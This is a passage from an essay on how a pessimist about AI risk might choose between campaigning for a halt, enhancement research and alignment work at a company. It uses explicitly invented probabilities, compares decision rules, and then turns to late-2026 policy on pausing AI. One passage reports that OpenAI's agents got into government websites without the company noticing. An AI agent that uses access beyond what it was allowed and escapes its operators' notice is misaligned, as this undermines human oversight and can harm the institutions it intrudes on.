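H must be above 5 for someone who puts that probability at 5%, and above 80 for someone who puts it at 80%. wolajacy's argument assumes a moderate risk, so it has little force against a pessimist, who could accept all its claims about investors and still want the pause.

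Maxipok sharpens the conflict because giving up superintelligence forever might count as an existential catastrophe. Someone who counted it as one would rank a permanent stop no higher than extinction. They could still support a pause if they agreed with Grace about restarting. A 90% chance of restarting and a 50% chance of success afterward give a 45% chance of success overall, nine times the pessimist's 5%.

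### Three careers with invented numbers

A pessimist choosing a career might compare campaigning for an international halt, researching human intelligence enhancement, and working on alignment inside an AI company. The table compares these options in the two worlds used earlier. The hard world is 90% likely, and humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival there because companies can't solve alignment in time and only a long delay would help much. The milder world is 10% likely, and humanity has a 30% chance there because good alignment work at a company might be enough.

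Each career can also do harm. The campaign might slow only the careful companies, as Alexander fears. Enhancement might produce cleverer people who build dangerous AI sooner. An alignment researcher might help a company attract money and race faster. All chances are expressed per million, and every input is invented.

| | Halt campaign | Enhancement research | Company job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard world: chance of turning disaster into survival | 2.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
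| Hard world: chance of turning survival into disaster | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Milder world: chance of turning disaster into survival | 20 | 1 | 80 |
| Milder world: chance of turning survival into disaster | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| Lives saved by donating part of the salary | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Result: added survival probability | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| Result: change in average log odds, in millionths of a bit | +2,600 | +3,900 | −100 |
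| Result: score for personal impact | 1.3 | 2.2 | 4.3 |

By added probability, the company job comes first, the campaign second and enhancement third. The job's figure is

0.9 × (0.1 − 0.2) + 0.1 × (80 − 40) ≈ 3.9

Nearly all of it comes from the milder world, which the pessimist thinks is 10% likely. If that world is less than about 7% likely, enhancement comes first. The harm done by the job matters just as much. If the job's chance of causing disaster in the milder world is 50 in a million instead of 40, the campaign comes first. Nobody can measure that difference, and it is much smaller than the gap between Amodei's and Raemon's views of Anthropic's influence.

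Added probability also treats every surviving world as equally good. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and people solve alignment. Takeovers led only by the head of an AI company account for about 8%. That figure is low mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. Suppose 8% of the job's successes ended this way and the other careers carried no such risk. If rule by a tiny group were as bad as extinction, the job's net gain would fall to about 3.3 in a million and it would still rank first. If such rule were worse than extinction by as much as ordinary survival is better, the gain would be 2.6 in a million and the job would rank last.

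Enhancement raises average log odds the most and the campaign the second most, while the company job lowers them. A given change in survival probability counts about 210 times as much in the hard world as in the milder one, so the job's tiny net harm in the hard world outweighs its large benefit in the milder one. This is a practical case of the lottery objection, because a pessimist who followed this rule would turn down the career that adds the most to humanity's chance of survival.

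Enhancement keeps its lead on this measure only if its chance of helping in the hard world stays above about 2.1 in a million. The table's figure of 3.1 in a million is generous because it depends on there being time for children to be born and grow up. Suppose the pessimist reached that figure by giving a long enough delay a 10% chance. If they came to expect superintelligence in 2027, as Kokotajlo does, and lowered that chance to 2%, the figure would fall to about 0.6 in a million. Enhancement would then be far behind the campaign on both added probability and average log odds. A successful halt would provide the time enhancement needs, so the campaign and enhancement research compete less than the table suggests.

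A moral limit against helping to build something that might kill everyone removes the company job, whatever its score. The campaign then ranks first by added probability, and enhancement second. The job ranks first again if someone decides that testing models for deception doesn't count as helping to build them. Some people think it is wrong to select embryos for intelligence, and a limit against that could remove enhancement. A limit on lying would rule out a campaign that exaggerated the evidence to frighten voters, but would still allow an honest campaign.

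Some people reject an absolute ban but think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. They can count each chance of causing disaster more heavily than an equal chance of preventing it. If harm counts 1.5 times as much as benefit, enhancement scores 2.6, the campaign 2.5 and the company job 1.8, which reverses the ranking by added probability. The job loses first place once harm counts about 1.3 times as much as benefit. Many people who would never call themselves deontologists probably weight harm at least that heavily.

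With an aversion to making no difference, the company job ranks far ahead because of its donations. The personal score uses the square root of the number of lives a person saves, so saving eight billion counts only about 89,000 times as much as saving one. Each career has only a few chances in a million of saving humanity, which adds less than half a point to its score. The rest of the score comes from donations, at about $5,000 per life saved. The sixteen lives saved by donations add four points to the job's score, even though its chance of saving humanity is worth about 31,000 lives on average.

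Anyone who chose the job for that reason would be choosing it for the salary they could donate. Enhancement would come first if they gave away less than about $18,000 over their career, and the job would come last if they gave nothing. If the same cautious standard were applied to 10,000 people who all made the same choice, the options would again rank by added probability, provided the people's effects simply add up. The effects of enhancement work probably wouldn't, because its high figure depends on being one of the first few people in the field.

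### What late-2026 politics says about a halt

If the campaign's chance of helping in the hard world rose from 2.2 to about 3.3 in a million, it would rank first by both added probability and average log odds. The estimate of that chance depends largely on whether governments would ever agree to stop, and several official statements from late 2026 are relevant to that question.

On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made commitments on slowing down. Experts in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed what those commitments would mean for relations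 with China. Neither Guterres nor the companies proposed the indefinite global ban that MIRI wants.

The American government's main step points the other way. On September 29 company executives and President Trump signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. The signing came days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator, and that it hadn't noticed at the time. A pessimist could reasonably conclude that even an embarrassing failure of control wasn't enough to produce binding rules. Amodei, whose company has done more than most to slow itself down, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

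The strength of a statement like Guterres's as evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if a treaty were within reach. A secretary-general would probably call for global cooperation either way. If his call was only 1.1 times as likely in a world heading for a treaty, someone who gave a treaty a 5% chance should now give it about 5.5%. They would need to reach 7.5% to raise the campaign's figure to 3.3, assuming that figure rises in proportion to the chance of a treaty. That would take about five independent signals of the same strength and no evidence against a treaty. Five speeches by officials who are all reacting to the same rogue agents wouldn't be enough, because they aren't independent. A single act that required a real concession could be enough, such as American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's data centers.
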